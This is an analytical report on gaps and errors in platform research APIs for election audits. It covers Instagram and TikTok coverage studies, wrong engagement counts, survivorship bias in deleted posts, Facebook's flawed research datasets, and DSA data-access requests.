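A research API's documentation gives its rules, but not how much of a real feed researchers can retrieve. To measure that, researchers need a separate record of the posts the platform displayed. They then look up each post in the API and count how many it returns. Bekavac and Mayer did this for Instagram and TikTok during two election campaigns and presented the results in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

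### Two feeds from two elections

The study used one sockpuppet account on each platform. The Instagram account scrolled through the "Explore" page from 16 July to 6 November 2024, the day after the US presidential election. The TikTok account scrolled through the "For You" feed from 8 January to 25 February 2025, around the German federal election. (One appendix swaps these dates, but the main text and the table of account settings agree.) Both accounts were set up as adult men in Switzerland and followed political accounts. An AI model scored each post for its relevance to the election, and the account liked the posts that scored high enough. About 41% of the resulting Instagram feed was political, compared with 9.7% of the TikTok feed.

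Together the accounts collected more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours of scrolling. Each time the platform recommended a post, the software saved everything the platform sent to the browser, so later deletions could not affect the record.

Between March and June 2025, Bekavac and Mayer searched for the posts in the research APIs. On TikTok they looked up each video by its ID. On Instagram they uploaded the accounts' addresses to the Meta Content Library and then searched for each post's caption among the accounts that the library recognised. They manually checked 79 posts without captions and 35 with duplicate captions.

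The table gives the main results and the basis of each.

| Result | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram posts accessible | 50.65% | Follower counts in the feed, compared with Meta's old minimum of 25,000 |
| Instagram posts accessible under later minimums | 88.55% (1,000 followers); 97.53% (100 followers) | The same calculation |
| TikTok posts accessible | About 75% | Lookup of each video by its ID |
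| TikTok posts no longer online | 17.7% on 17 February 2025; 23.3% on 4 March | Repeated checks of the collected videos |
| TikTok posts still online on 4 March | 53.57% of political posts; 79.15% of others | The same checks, split by political relevance |
| TikTok posts by users under 18 | 0.64% | TikTok's age rule, applied to the feed |
| Stories and live broadcasts accessible | 0% | The APIs' delays |
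| Instagram metadata fields accessible | 100 of 236 | A single post |
| TikTok metadata fields accessible | 32 of 186 | Other researchers' comparison from July 2023 |

### Instagram

The best-known result, that researchers can reach only about half of what Instagram shows, was calculated from follower counts. It is the share of posts in the sockpuppet account's feed that came from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, the minimum Meta applied for researcher access throughout the months when the sockpuppet was scrolling.

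Actual searches would have produced a different figure for Instagram. By March 2025 Meta had lowered the minimum to 1,000 followers, so a search should have found up to 88.55% of the posts. The accessible and excluded shares also add up to 100%, so no posts were counted as having disappeared since the autumn. According to an appendix, the study's coverage rates include such losses, but that can't be true of the Instagram figure.

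The calculation probably overstates what the rule excluded, because Bekavac and Mayer counted all accounts below the cutoff, whereas Meta's minimum applied only to unverified personal accounts. In the summer of 2024, for example, the library would have included posts from a local candidate's creator account with 8,000 followers, but the calculation would count them as missing. The old rule therefore excluded at most 49.35% of this feed, and the current one would exclude at most 2.47%. Deleted posts would also be missing, but the study has no figure for deletions on Instagram.

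Researchers who want to download posts, not just view them, may still be unable to get up to half the feed. Meta gives a 25,000-follower minimum for downloads on one of its pages, and that minimum does apply to business and creator accounts.

Nearly half of the posts that Instagram recommended to this account came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, and one in nine came from accounts with fewer than 1,000. This is good evidence against using follower counts as a stand-in for reach. But it comes from one politically oriented account, and a feed full of footballers and pop stars might have a much smaller share of posts from small accounts.

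### TikTok

The 75% for TikTok comes from looking up individual videos. It is very close to the 76.66% of videos still online on 4 March 2025, around the time the lookups began. The API therefore seems to have returned nearly every video that still existed, and most of the missing videos had probably been deleted or made private. TikTok's API thus performed much better than "a quarter of posts missing" suggests, although this doesn't help an auditor who needs the missing videos.

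At the first check on 17 February, at most 40 days after TikTok had shown these videos to the sockpuppet, 17.73% were gone. The share rose to 18.49% two days later and to 23.34% by 4 March, nine days after the election. Depending on the date of the check, between 32.5% and 42% of the missing videos had passed 100,000 plays, and between 7% and 9.6% had passed a million.

All the percentages in these three checks correspond to whole numbers out of 784, so the sample was probably 784 videos. If so, only about ten to eighteen of the missing videos had more than a million plays. Bekavac and Mayer distinguish deleted videos from those unavailable for other reasons, such as a switch to a private account, but they could not tell whether TikTok or the user had deleted a video. The 23.34% therefore measures disappearance and is not a moderation rate.

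The gap between political and other videos is the most striking result for an election auditor, but "political" has a narrow meaning here. The AI model was told to score whether a video supported the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and to give zero to any video that rejected the party or didn't refer to it. An advertisement for the Greens would therefore presumably have counted as non-political. The result is about videos favourable to the AfD, of which only a little over half were still online.

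If 9.7% of the 784 videos were political, the comparison covers only about 76 videos, and the 53.57% figure has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for a gap of more than 25 points. But several of the videos may have come from the same account, and they would all have disappeared together if TikTok or the owner closed it. The study doesn't show whether videos for other parties disappeared as often.

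Five creators made the 0.64% of videos that TikTok's age rule would exclude. An audit of risks to minors would probably miss a far larger share, since a teenager's feed likely contains more videos by other teenagers.

### Stories and live broadcasts

Researchers can retrieve 0% of stories and live broadcasts through the APIs because neither format lasts as long as the APIs' delays. Neither sockpuppet watched stories, so the study doesn't show how much of an ordinary user's time on Instagram is spent on this missing content, but Bekavac and Mayer cite platform reports that most Instagram users watch stories every day.

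They also say that saved highlights are unavailable, but Meta added these to the library on 11 November 2024. Live broadcasts and unsaved stories are still missing, which could be a serious omission. In the weeks before the German election, for example, Elon Musk interviewed the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, live on X. Researchers could study a recording of such a prominent event, but not small broadcasts that nobody recorded.

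### Missing metadata

Instagram sent the browser 236 data fields when it displayed one post. The Meta Content Library's API provides 100 of them (42%), and its web tool provides 14. Sordo Ruz, Degeling and Meßmer, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, found in July 2023 that TikTok's research API provided 32 fields, while TikTok sent 186 to a web browser and 845 to its Android app. By that count, the API omitted 83% of the web fields and 96% of the app fields.

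The number of missing fields is a poor measure of how much information is lost. One missing Instagram field appears from its name to control whether the app previews more comments, which an election audit doesn't need to know. Another, "integrity_review_decision", may record a moderator's verdict, which could be more useful to an audit than the other 135 missing fields combined. Judging by their names, other fields may record that Instagram has detected AI-generated material or made a post harder to share.

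Meta doesn't document these fields, so Bekavac and Mayer had to infer their meaning from the names. Comparing the fields in one post shows only that Meta's servers send fields with those names. Some may be empty for almost every post, or left over from a feature Meta has abandoned. A researcher could test this by collecting several thousand posts and checking how often each field has a value, and whether posts with an apparent limit on sharing spread less.

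TikTok's figure of 83% is also out of date. *Harnessing Big Data, Hindered by Bias* (Bai and Gu, 2026) lists several fields that TikTok's API gained in or after July 2024, including a video's exact length, the number of users who saved it as a favourite, and labels such as a notice directing viewers to information about the US elections. TikTok therefore now gives researchers some labels, though election notices are probably among the least sensitive. They show that TikTok recognised a video as being about an election, but not whether it judged the video misleading or showed it to fewer people.

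### A test with 260,000 links

*TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test of the API, using about 260,000 video links from viewing histories that TikTok users had donated for research. Most of the team worked at AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates how platforms' algorithms behave. They requested the videos' metadata in batches of 100 and received nothing for 70,239 of them. The API gave no reason, so they scraped TikTok's website and found that about 64% of the missing videos were still public.

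The team then found that if a batch contained some videos that were no longer public, the API could also leave out public ones. By regrouping the videos and finally requesting them one by one, the team recovered 12,373 that were missing from the first response, almost 5% of the collection. But requesting every video separately is hardly practical, because at TikTok's limit of 1,000 requests a day, 260,000 links would take about 260 days.

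Converted into shares of the full collection, the results were roughly these:

| Outcome | Share of donated links |
|---|---|
| Returned at the first attempt | 73% |
| Returned after further attempts | 5% |
| No longer public | 10% |
| Public, but not returned | 12% |

The team's main finding, that the API failed to supply one in eight videos, comes from the last row. Among videos that were still public, it failed to supply nearly 14%. When the team stopped testing on 16 May 2025 to write up the results, they had confirmed 18,961 failures, about 7% of the collection, by requesting videos individually. The true figure is probably closer to one in eight than to 7%, because the individual requests had recovered only a few hundred extra videos.

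Some of the gaps have an explanation. TikTok's documentation excludes videos from Canada, though the team learned of this only during the investigation. Almost 10,000 of the missing videos were advertisements. Another 32 were TikTok's own announcements, including one in which its chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, responded to a proposed ban in the United States. That video had more than 30 million views and was plainly political, so its absence is hard to justify. The team could not explain why about 21% of the original 70,239 videos, or nearly 6% of the whole collection, were missing. Some may have come from minors, but a random check suggested that this wasn't the only cause.

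The API also excluded some accounts entirely. Of 163 accounts with at least five videos in the collection and none in the API, 90 were registered in Canada. Several of the other 73 accounts belonged to Canadians, even though TikTok listed them under another country. TikTok may be using location data that it doesn't share with researchers, which would make the exclusion consistent but impossible for them to predict.

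### A second sample

People who donate their data may not be typical, so Entrena-Serrano and colleagues also tested videos from a feed without user history. From 14 to 20 May 2025, they recorded the first 100 videos that TikTok's German "For You" page showed each day to a logged-out visitor. For each creator with enough videos, they randomly picked ten that were at least three days old and looked them up. They excluded newer videos because many lookups failed for up to 72 hours after posting, longer than the 48 hours given in TikTok's documentation.

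The final sample had 339 creators, none of them listed as Canadian. The API returned all ten videos for 69.3% of them and none for five (1.5%), including the British newspaper *The Sun*, with 30 million followers, and the American sports publisher Barstool Sports, with 47 million. It returned only some of the videos for the remaining 99 or so. At least 4.4% of the videos were therefore missing, a minimum that assumes each of those 99 creators lacked only one.

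These results seem to conflict with the lookups by Bekavac and Mayer, which suggest that the API returned nearly all surviving videos. If it had failed on 14% of them, coverage would have been about 66% instead of 75%. But the donated links included many advertisements and Canadian videos, which may have been rare in a feed built around German politics. Small differences in method, such as whether a team repeats a failed request, could also matter. For ordinary public videos in Europe in 2025, the API therefore probably missed between almost none and about one in twenty, and it probably missed a larger share of advertisements.

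An auditor can't easily correct for such a loss, because the API doesn't indicate which videos it omits. Both teams could count the missing videos only because they started with a list from another source, which a researcher searching by hashtag doesn't have.

Entrena-Serrano and colleagues also set up a public dashboard that checks ten popular missing videos every day. Most stayed unavailable throughout the first month. Because the team chose only videos that were already missing, the dashboard can show whether TikTok repairs a known fault but not the general failure rate. TikTok extended the API in February 2026, after all of these tests, and this may have filled some of the unexplained gaps.

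### Wrong view counts

Even when an API returns a post, the engagement counts can be wrong. In *Beyond the margin of error*, Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025) compared the view, like, share and comment counts from TikTok's API with those on its public website. Two teams with separate API access made the comparison independently, one using videos about tobacco and the other using videos about elections. Both found significant differences in all four counts. View counts were the least accurate, with the API regularly reporting values several orders of magnitude too low.

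*Why Platform Data is Essential to Public Health Efforts in Tobacco Control* (Pearson, 2025) reports that the API undercounted views by over 90% for most of the videos, and by more than 5 million views in one case. The audit also found public videos that the API did not return, and errors when researchers filtered by username. Because the two teams used different accounts and topics, a mistake in one team's code is unlikely to have caused the discrepancy.

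This audit's data came from before July 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* describes another team that found serious faults in TikTok's data while studying several platforms around the June 2024 European Parliament elections. It reports that TikTok repaired the API in July, while Entrena-Serrano and colleagues date the apparent repair to September. Either way, the repair came after the elections, and researchers who had already downloaded their data would have had to collect it again.

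Bekavac and Mayer cite the same audit as evidence that TikTok's counts are often much too low, but they didn't repeat the comparison, so their citation doesn't show that the fault persists. The documented delay of up to ten days does persist, but it is a different problem from a permanently wrong count.

Bai and Gu's study appeared in January 2026, but its data also predates the repair. They took videos that 14 British and American comedians had posted between 2020 and 2022, and compared counts they had collected by hand between April and July 2023 with the API's counts from April 2024. After adjusting for differences between creators, topics and years, they found that the API's view counts were about 15% lower. Views only accumulate, so the later counts should have been higher, which means the real shortfall was larger than 15%. The API's comment counts were about 23% higher and its share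 counts were two and a half times as high, although some of that increase could be real growth between the two dates. Like counts showed no clear difference.

A 15% shortfall is far smaller than the losses of over 90% that Pearson reports. The comedians' videos were all more than a year old when Bai and Gu queried the API, so TikTok's archive may have had more time to update their view counts. If so, recent election videos would have had some of the largest shortfalls.

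Bai and Gu also found that the API returned more videos than the manual collection, 7,884 against 6,373, but one comedian, Spencer Wuah, accounted for 2,346 of the API's videos and only 449 of those collected manually. Without him, the API returned about 6% fewer videos than the manual search, though part of that difference may be due to videos deleted in the meantime. Transcripts were available for only about one video in ten, which limits keyword searches because a speaker may name a candidate who isn't mentioned in the caption.

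### Meta's own tests

Meta's published figures look far better than any of these. *Search quality approach* reports "recall", the share of matching posts that a search returns. Meta searched for about 50 English words, such as "sugar" and "transphobic", and compared the results with a list drawn from its own databases. In tests from 1 to 5 December 2024, median recall was 99% for both Facebook and Instagram posts. Results in German were about as good, except that the search can't process keywords containing the letter "ß".

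Meta's figure doesn't contradict the calculation of 50%, because the two have different denominators. Meta measures only how well the search finds posts that Meta has decided to include. Posts from personal accounts with too few followers are not among the expected results, so their absence doesn't lower the score. The test also covered only Instagram posts from the previous day and Facebook posts from the previous two days, which left little time for users or moderators to delete anything. Meta also excluded searches with more than 100,000 results, a limit that a search for "election" could exceed in the week of a vote.

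However, the search has improved a great deal. An earlier edition of Meta's *Search quality* gives results for November 2023, when Meta was still testing the library. A search for the 1,000 most viewed posts on a topic typically returned 63% of them on Facebook and 73% on Instagram. By December 2024, both figures were 99%. The downloadable part of the library had a lower recall, 91% in October 2024.

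Meta also tested whether the posts its search returned were representative, for example in their engagement and in who had posted them. A perfectly random selection would pass about 95% of these tests. Instagram posts did, but Facebook posts passed only 60%, which is surprising given the search's 99% recall. A few missing posts with very large audiences could have distorted the averages. Meta also says its comparison list contains some posts it should have excluded, which could instead explain the result. Researchers would need to know which explanation is correct to estimate average views on Facebook.

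What researchers can retrieve from the Meta Content Library depends heavily on which accounts Meta makes eligible. In an outside test in early 2024, Pearson and his colleagues looked for 40 accounts owned by tobacco brands and found only 12. The library left out every account whose settings required viewers to be at least 18, so no search could have retrieved those accounts. The team hasn't repeated the test, but Meta still warns that age-restricted posts may not appear.

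### X and YouTube

There is much less evidence on X and YouTube, and it concerns reliability more than coverage. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), a study of the corrections that users attach to posts on X, collected data from X's API every five minutes. The API sometimes returned counts of a post's replies, likes and reposts but not its views. For some posts it never supplied a particular count, and for others it stopped supplying one partway through. The frequent requests filled most of the gaps, and those that remained had little effect on the study. A team that looked up each post only once, perhaps to save money, could not have told a temporary failure from a permanent one.

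On YouTube, the main concern is search. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) describes earlier findings that the platform's API can behave inconsistently and return seemingly biased results. Keyword searches make it very difficult to draw a random sample, and some researchers suspect that this difficulty comes from how the system works, not from occasional errors. If two teams search for the same candidate and get different results, neither can treat its collection as a fair sample of the videos on YouTube.

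### The platforms' replies

Too Long Didn't Read's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers* reports that TikTok told *WIRED* it had given access to more than 1,500 research teams and approved 130 applications in the EU within six months. TikTok considers its tools compliant with the DSA but "would welcome further public guidance". Meta replied that CrowdTangle had covered only a fraction of its public data and called the Meta Content Library and its API "the most comprehensive research tools to date".

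An auditor needs to know how the library compares with what users see. Meta's comparison with CrowdTangle, an older tool, may well be right, but it doesn't show this. Similarly, the number of teams with access to TikTok's API doesn't show how many videos the API omits. Entrena-Serrano and colleagues asked TikTok about the omissions, sent it examples of missing videos and shared their report before publication. TikTok agreed to a meeting but had not publicly explained the gaps when the report came out.

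## Can missing data change what an audit concludes?

Missing posts can change an audit's conclusion if they differ from the rest in the respect that the auditor is studying. An auditor who retrieves 95% of the posts about an election can then be badly wrong about what share of them were misleading. If the missing posts don't differ in that respect, retrieving half can be enough for a correct estimate.

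Suppose users posted 10,000 videos about a vote, 1,000 of them with a false claim, and a server fault deleted half of the videos at random. The auditor would find about 500 false videos among the remaining 5,000, so the estimated share would still be about 10%, though slightly less precise. To work out the total number of false videos, the auditor would have to know that half were missing. Random loss does more damage to a search for coordinated accounts. If half the accounts were missing, only about a quarter of the pairs that act together would still have both accounts in the data.

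Twitter once offered researchers a free stream of tweets that matched chosen keywords. When the matches exceeded 1% of all tweets, the stream returned only some of them, and Twitter didn't explain how it chose. *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared this stream with the "Firehose", Twitter's expensive feed of every public tweet. Over four weeks, the researchers collected 528,592 tweets, mostly about Syria, from the free stream and 1,280,344 from the Firehose. The free stream covered 43.5% of the tweets on an average day, and less when activity surged.

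The team then drew random samples from the Firehose, each the same size as the free stream's collection. These samples reproduced the ranking of the most common hashtags well, whereas the free stream was unreliable and sometimes partly reversed the order. Because the collections were equally small, the amount of missing data can't explain the difference. *When is it Biased?* (2014) found that another Twitter feed, the Sample API, was a genuine random sample. For a topic that accounted for 10% of all tweets, the Sample API would provide only a tenth as many tweets as the free stream, but without the bias. Morstatter and colleagues showed that research based on the free stream could be wrong, but did not show that any particular published study was wrong.

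### How far a share can shift

When one kind of post disappears more often than the rest, the effect on its share is easy to calculate. Let p be the true share of that kind of post, a the fraction of those posts that survive until the researcher collects them, and b the fraction of all other posts that survive. Then:

**observed share = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)**

The observed share is the number of surviving posts of the kind under study divided by the number of all surviving posts. If posts of that kind survive at the same rate as other posts, the rate cancels out and the observed share is correct, however few posts are left.

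On TikTok, Bekavac and Mayer found that 53.57% of political videos survived, compared with 79.15% of the others. In their study, "political" meant favourable to the AfD. If 10% of the original videos were political, the surviving political videos would be 5.4% of the original collection (0.10 × 0.5357) and the other survivors 71.2% (0.90 × 0.7915). Political videos would then make up 7.0% of the surviving videos. A true share of 30% would appear as 22.5%.

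These rates come from one account's feed and show whether videos stayed online, so they don't include any further losses in the API. Combined with the feed's actual political share of 9.7%, they imply that 76.7% of all videos stayed online, almost exactly what Bekavac and Mayer measured.

The gap can be much wider. In *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, Elmas (2023) took tweets that the Internet Archive had saved as people posted them and tried to retrieve them again in October 2021. Of a random set of tweets from 2020, 61% were still available. Only 15% of the tweets mentioning QAnon, a conspiracy theory, were still available, probably because Twitter had suspended 70,000 accounts that promoted it. The table applies these rates to the formula and adds two hypothetical cases.

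| Case | Posts studied that survive (a) | Other posts that survive (b) | A true 10% appears as | A true 30% appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random loss (hypothetical) | 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Political videos on TikTok | 53.57% | 79.15% | 7.0% | 22.5% |
| QAnon tweets | 15% | 61% | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| Harmful posts that moderators nearly always remove (hypothetical) | 5% | 80% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

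An audit can have most of a platform's posts and still greatly underestimate the share that are harmful, if harmful posts are rare and more likely to be missing. Suppose 1% of all posts are harmful, and only a tenth of those remain in the data, compared with 96% of the others. The auditor would have 95% of all posts but would find that only about 0.1% of them were harmful.

The bias can also reverse the trend an auditor sees. Suppose harmful posts rose from 10% to 15% of election posts between two votes, while their survival rate fell from 80% to 40% because the platform removed more of them. If 80% of other posts survived both times, the harmful share in the auditor's data would fall from 10% to about 8%. The platform might deserve credit for removing more posts, but exposure to them could still have grown if most views came before removal.

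### Correcting the error

The same formula can be reversed. If q is the observed share, the true share is q·b / (q·b + (1 − q)·a). But the auditor needs to know at least the ratio of the two survival rates. An observed share of 7% means a true share of 10% with the TikTok rates, 23% with the QAnon rates, and 55% with the rates in the last row of the table. The surviving posts look the same in each case, so the auditor can't tell from them which correction is right.

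Even a measured survival rate is uncertain. Bekavac and Mayer's rate for political videos is probably based on only about 76 videos. With its margin of error alone, an observed 7% could correspond to an actual 8% to 12%, approximately. The rates may also be quite different at the next election or for another party.

If a platform disclosed only how many posts were missing, the auditor could still calculate a range for the share of all posts that are harmful. Suppose a fifth of all posts are missing and 7% of the remaining posts are harmful. The true share is then between 5.6%, if none of the missing posts were harmful, and 25.6%, if all of them were. To narrow that range, the auditor needs either a record made while the posts were still online or the platform's own record of the missing posts.

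### Survivorship bias in published research

The clearest evidence that survivorship bias has led researchers to wrong conclusions comes from Turkey. Elmas describes earlier work with co-authors which found that bots had created at least 47% of local Twitter trends from scratch. For 70% of these fake trends, every tweet that made the topic trend had since disappeared. At least five published studies had attributed a bot campaign to the public because their authors could no longer collect the bots' tweets, and collecting more of the surviving tweets would not have corrected the error.

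Missing data could similarly have misled a researcher who began collecting QAnon tweets in late 2021 into concluding that Twitter users had mostly rejected the theory. The missing tweets often contained slogans such as "#GreatAwakening", while those still online were more likely to use the phrase "conspiracy theory", so most of the tweets still online seem to have come from critics. The share of tweets that an automated classifier marked as hate speech was 5.4 percentage points higher among those still online. Elmas suggests that the theory's promoters may have written more positively than its critics.

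Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, tested how the loss would affect a real election study. The political scientist Taegyoon Kim had studied violent language in tweets around the 2020 US election and published the ID numbers of 215,923 violent tweets. In November 2022 Küpfer could retrieve only 35,552 of them, or 16.47%, and repeated part of the analysis with those:

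- Kim had found that violent tweets targeted women in politics more, after allowing for party, office and number of followers. In the surviving tweets the effect was close to zero.
- Republicans had received 69% of the mentions in Kim's comparison by party, but only about half in Küpfer's.
- The surviving tweets did not follow the original timeline in early January 2021, when rioters stormed the US Capitol.

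Someone who started two years after Kim, with the same question and method, would have missed one of the main findings, though this doesn't cast doubt on Kim's result.

Küpfer also partly corrected for the missing tweets by resampling the surviving ones 1,000 times to match the original mix of parties and genders. The estimate for women then no longer differed significantly from Kim's, although it was much less precise. But Küpfer could do this only because Kim had published the original proportions, which an auditor who collects the data late would not normally have.

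Data loss doesn't always do this much harm. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) examined 30 collections with more than 147 million tweets from 2012 to 2016 and found that the surviving text was still largely representative. Some of the collections were about events such as the Super Bowl, where moderators had little reason to intervene. Küpfer found that in datasets from political science papers, 78% of tweets on non-sensitive topics were still available, but only 36% of those on sensitive topics such as hate speech, disinformation or terrorism.

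Missing data can leave some findings largely unchanged, even on a sensitive topic. Elmas retrieved 56.9% of the tweets from an earlier study of how Americans discuss immigration. Of the tweets that presented immigrants as a threat, 45.6% were still available, compared with 65.5% of those that presented them as victims. Threat was still the most common of these themes, and the overall ranking changed little. An auditor using the remaining tweets would have correctly identified the most common theme but understated how common it was.

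Collecting posts early reduces the bias, but the delay before posts appear in a research API limits how early researchers can start. *PoliTok-DE* (2025) describes a dataset, designed for studying deletion, of TikTok posts about the Saxon state election of September 2024 and the German federal election of February 2025. The team found posts through TikTok's research API, downloaded the videos from the website, and later checked which posts had disappeared. This preserved many posts that TikTok or their owners deleted after collection. But the dataset misses posts that were removed before TikTok added them to the API, and these fastest removals may well include the most obvious violations.

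TikTok's refresh rule then reintroduces the bias into collections that were free of it. A team that followed the rule for a year would end up with much the same posts as a team that started collecting a year late.

### Late view counts

An outdated view count can mislead an auditor as much as a missing post. Suppose two candidates each have 10 million views on election day. The first gained them steadily over three months, while the second received 9 million in the final week. If the API's counts are ten days old, the first candidate appears to have about 9 million views and the second no more than 1 million. The auditor would miss the kind of sudden rise that made people suspicious in Romania. A uniform error would do less harm here. If the API undercounted every video by 15%, the two candidates would still look equal.

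Late view counts also obscure the order of events. If fake comments caused the recommender system to promote a video, the comments should have arrived before the views increased. If the video was already popular, many of the views should have come before the comments. When the view count updates only once every ten days, an auditor can't distinguish between these explanations, even with the exact time of every comment.

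Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, TikTok's API had delays and also returned wrong and incomplete data. According to Tech Policy Press, a team studying about 400 European parties found that the API reported the sum of comments and saves as the number of comments. Requests for follower lists also stopped after about 3,000 accounts. The team noticed the problems because some numbers looked odd, and could confirm them only by scraping TikTok's website.

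Someone had quite likely already drawn conclusions from the bad numbers, but the article doesn't identify a published study that did. The audit by Pearson and colleagues found view counts several orders of magnitude too low, but it doesn't identify a particular wrong conclusion either. Still, errors of that size could easily change which party or video an auditor considers most popular.

### Missing accounts and labels

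Meta's follower minimum could make a coordinated campaign look spontaneous. Suppose 300 new personal accounts on Instagram post the same clip about a candidate, and only two of them have more than 100 followers. A researcher using the Meta Content Library would find only those two posts, which wouldn't look suspicious.

Networks are difficult to reconstruct even when the platform doesn't exclude small accounts. Morstatter and colleagues tried to identify the accounts retweeted by the most users. With one day of data from the free stream, they found on average only about four of the true top ten. With all 28 days combined, they found 73 of the top 100, but still only four of the top ten. An investigator looking for the leaders of a campaign could therefore name the wrong accounts.

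Gaps can also depend on who made the video. TikTok's API supplied Bai and Gu with few transcripts, and these were more often for videos by American men. If the same pattern held for politicians, a search for candidates' statements about migration would find too few women, and an auditor might conclude that women had avoided the subject.

Missing moderation labels make it hard to judge what the platform did. If a misleading video spreads quickly for two days and then stops, users may have lost interest, or the platform may have restricted it. Without the label and its date, the auditor can't credit the platform for acting or criticise it for waiting two days.

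Missing data can make comparisons between platforms unfair. Suppose two services have the same number of false election posts, seen by the same number of people. The first deletes 90% of the posts a week later, after most of those people have seen them. The second adds a prominent warning within an hour and leaves the posts online. A researcher who collects posts a month later, without data on warning labels, would find ten times as many false posts on the second service, so the service that reacted faster would look worse.

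### Missing data that exaggerate a risk

If harmless posts are more likely than harmful ones to be missing from the data, a risk looks larger than it is. The auditor then has most of the harmful posts but only part of the total to compare them with. For example, if 40% of the posts that users report to a platform turn out to be false, that doesn't mean 40% of all posts are false.

Facebook's dataset for Social Science One, a partnership between the company and academics, had missing data that could change an audit's conclusions. It covered more than 38 million web links and showed how many people had viewed, clicked or shared them. To protect privacy, Facebook included only links that about 100 or more users had shared publicly. *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with records from Nielsen, a research company that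 tracked every website its panel of Americans visited on desktop computers. Fake-news sites received 2.5% of the clicks from Facebook's news feed in the Nielsen data for December 2018, but 10% in Facebook's dataset.

The team then looked up a sample of the Nielsen links in Facebook's dataset. It contained 84% of the fake-news links, 50% of the links to other news and 23% of the rest. People tend to share sensational news publicly, but they may click on a shop's advertisement without sharing it. In the formula, a is 84% and b averages about 30%, so a true share of 2.5% should appear as roughly 7%. This explained most, but not all, of the difference between 2.5% and 10%.

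The 100-share minimum also distorts comparisons between countries. A false story can reach 100 public shares much more easily in India than in a small country, so fake news would seem more common in India even if people in both places clicked on it equally often. Few people publicly share material that spreads mainly through advertising, such as a targeted appeal for political donations, so an auditor could underestimate paid disinformation while overestimating fake news in general.

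A second fault came to light in September 2021, when the New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the dataset covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. Researchers had been using it for two years. Feinberg reported in *The Independent* that Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, discovered the error by comparing the dataset with information Facebook had published separately.

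Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis with corrected data and published the results in a 2022 addendum to their paper. The missing users had clicked on fake news less often, so adding them lowered the fake news share in Facebook's dataset from 10% to 7%, the same figure the team had found when it applied the sharing threshold to the Nielsen sample. The corrected figure was still three times the true share, down from four.

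The published figure of 10% was wrong, but the paper's main conclusion, that the dataset exaggerated fake news, was still right. The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so the company probably did not leave out those users to improve its image. Other studies based on the faulty data may have been affected more or less than this one, depending on how much their results relied on people with little interest in politics.

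### The dispute over Facebook's 2020 election study

Missing information about a platform can also lead people to misinterpret an otherwise careful experiment. As part of Meta's project with academics on the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues randomly gave some Facebook users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared them with users who kept the normal, algorithmically ranked feed. The normal feed had a 40.9% lower share of content from untrustworthy sources, which could suggest that Facebook's algorithm generally protects people from misinformation.

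Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues challenged that reading in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the normal feed to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news after the election. The original article did not report these changes. Using the same collection of links that Allen and colleagues had studied, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period after the election. They concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9% difference.

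By a rough calculation, if the changes had caused the whole 24% fall and had applied throughout the experiment, then without them the normal feed would have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9% less.

The true effect could be smaller or larger. The period of the changes only partly overlapped with the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that election misinformation may have surged at the same time, in which case the effect of the changes could have been larger than the 24% fall. The 100-share minimum probably affects their result less than it affected estimates of how common fake news was, because they used the same rule before and after the election. It could still distort the trend if people's public sharing habits changed.

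*Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al* (Beckwith, 2024) summarises the reply from Guess and colleagues. They accept that the normal feed changed during the experiment and that this may limit how far the results apply elsewhere, but they maintain that their conclusions are valid. They say the original article made clear that they compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook used at the time.

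Both sides therefore agree that the study doesn't show how Facebook's algorithm works in ordinary periods. Guess and colleagues assigned users to the two feeds at random, so they have a good case that the comparison was fair for the months they studied. Bagchi and colleagues also have a good case that readers needed to know about the emergency changes to interpret the comparison properly. The dispute suggests that leaving those changes out could mislead readers, but it doesn't prove that the measured difference was wrong.

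In 2024 the public still did not know exactly when Meta had made most of the 63 changes or what effect they had. Researchers also could not use the same dataset to look for similar changes around more recent elections, because Facebook had not updated it since 2022.

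## Can researchers obtain data that is not public?

Researchers can now request non-public data, such as a dated list of Meta's emergency changes, under Article 40(4) of the DSA. The detailed procedure is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (European Commission, 2025), a set of secondary rules that the Commission adopted to supplement the DSA. It has applied since 29 October 2025. By mid-September 2026, however, no regulator had approved a request, according to Bruns's report of Katrin Weller's keynote.

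### How a request works

Researchers apply through the Commission's online portal. They can send the application to the Digital Services Coordinator in their own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. Only the coordinator in the platform's country can approve it, and the home coordinator's opinion is not binding. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on applications for data from TikTok, Meta and most other large platforms. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to apply through their home coordinator first, because the regulator expects a high volume of applications.

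Applicants must meet the same conditions as for public data, including disclosing their funding and justifying the data and time period they request. They must also show that they belong to a research organisation and promise to publish the results free of charge. Universities anywhere in the world can apply, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*. Approval covers one project, and a team comparing TikTok with YouTube has to file two applications.

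Researchers can also request data that is available elsewhere, if they can justify it. One justification given in the delegated act's preamble is evidence that the available data is of poor quality. The tests that found public videos missing from TikTok's API could therefore support a request for a complete list.

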